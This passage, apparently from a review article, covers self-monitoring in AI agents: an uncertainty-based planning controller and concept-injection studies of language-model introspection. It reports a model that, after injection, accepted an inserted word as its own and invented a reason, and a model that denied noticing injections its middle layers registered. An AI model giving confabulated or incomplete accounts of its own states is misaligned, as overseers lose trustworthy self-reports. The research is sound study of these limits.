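Agents with connected modules did better than agents that could ignore their modules, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). The connected agents did not do significantly better than agents without self-monitoring (p = 0.67), and a larger network with no modules had the highest average. The self-model's predictions accounted for most of the improvement, but they also doubled the number of inputs to the part that chose actions.

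In the first design, the agent ignored the self-evaluation signal, and the signal had no measurable influence on its actions. This supports the view that the effect of self-evaluation depends on which parts of the system use its output. The connected design doesn't show that self-monitoring was worth having, but it may have had little to contribute in these small worlds.

### Knowing when to plan

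In *When to Plan* (July 2026), Labiosa and Hanna chose tasks in which an estimate of reliability should be useful. Their agents could act reactively or stop to plan. The reactive part was a group of four neural networks that had learned to imitate a planner on half the tasks, so it was good at those and often poor at the rest. Each action took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for every step planned.

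A separate controller decided whether to react or make a short, medium or long plan. It received an uncertainty score from the reactive networks, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of all three. For continuous movements, the score measured how much the four networks disagreed, and for discrete ones, how evenly their combined prediction was spread over the possible actions. The controller learned by trial and error to reach the goal quickly.

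The table gives the average total time in five environments, over 30 runs with different random seeds. The middle column shows the best fixed strategy in each environment, such as always reacting or always making a long plan.

| Environment | Controller with uncertainty score | Best fixed strategy | Controller without the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 73.9 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
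| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 16.1 |
| Solving a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

The controller beat every fixed strategy in every environment when it had the score. Removing the score raised the average time from 24.1 to 36.8, and switching still beat the best fixed strategy only with the robot arm. The score mattered most in the box-pushing environment, where a wrong move can make the task impossible. Removing the history raised the average time more, to 43.5, perhaps because the controller could no longer detect whether it was making progress.

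This controller learned how to use the score entirely through reward, but the score also gave it information that it couldn't fully recover from its other inputs. The result fits the claim by Jozefowiez and colleagues that how reward trains a response and what information the response uses are separate questions. It also fits the view that self-monitoring doesn't differ in kind from a trained response, since the controller treats the uncertainty of the reactive networks as one more input.

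Labiosa and Hanna then let the reactive networks keep learning from the plans in three of the environments. As the networks' uncertainty fell, the controller planned less and eventually only reacted. The controller was also still learning from reward, so the falling uncertainty may not fully explain the change. A cleaner test would be to freeze the controller, improve the reactive networks and check whether the controller still planned less. The planner also had a perfect model of the world, which made planning a safer response to uncertainty than it would usually be.

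### Can language models detect their own states?

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about introspection, so a fluent description of an inner state is weak evidence that they can detect one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic (2025) tested for detection by changing the state directly. He found the pattern of internal activity that a model produces for a concept such as "bread", added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept.

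Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the most effective settings, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. Its positive reports were therefore much more informative than its denials. If half of all trials contained an injection, and the model detected a fifth of the injections with no false alarms, 44 per cent of its denials would be wrong.

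Lindsey tested whether injecting a pattern just makes a model more likely to say "yes" by asking questions whose correct answer was "no". The injections didn't noticeably increase wrong answers. In another experiment, he put an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but when he had also injected the matching concept beforehand, it more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. This suggests that the model drew on some trace of its earlier activity, and that altering that trace could make its answers wrong.

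*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) repeated the injection test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and also found a success rate of 20 per cent. But performance collapsed when the question changed slightly, for example when the concepts were offered as multiple-choice options. The model was better at judging the strength of an injection, choosing the right level out of four up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model could do that by detecting a general disturbance, without access to the content of the thought.

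Hampton's distinction between public and private information suggests a stricter test, in which a model must know more about itself than another system could work out. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran such a test on 21 open models. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical or which word was likely to come next, and compared its answers with the probabilities it actually assigned. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, so on these questions the models showed no privileged access to themselves.

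A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied noticing anything, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from less than 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point.
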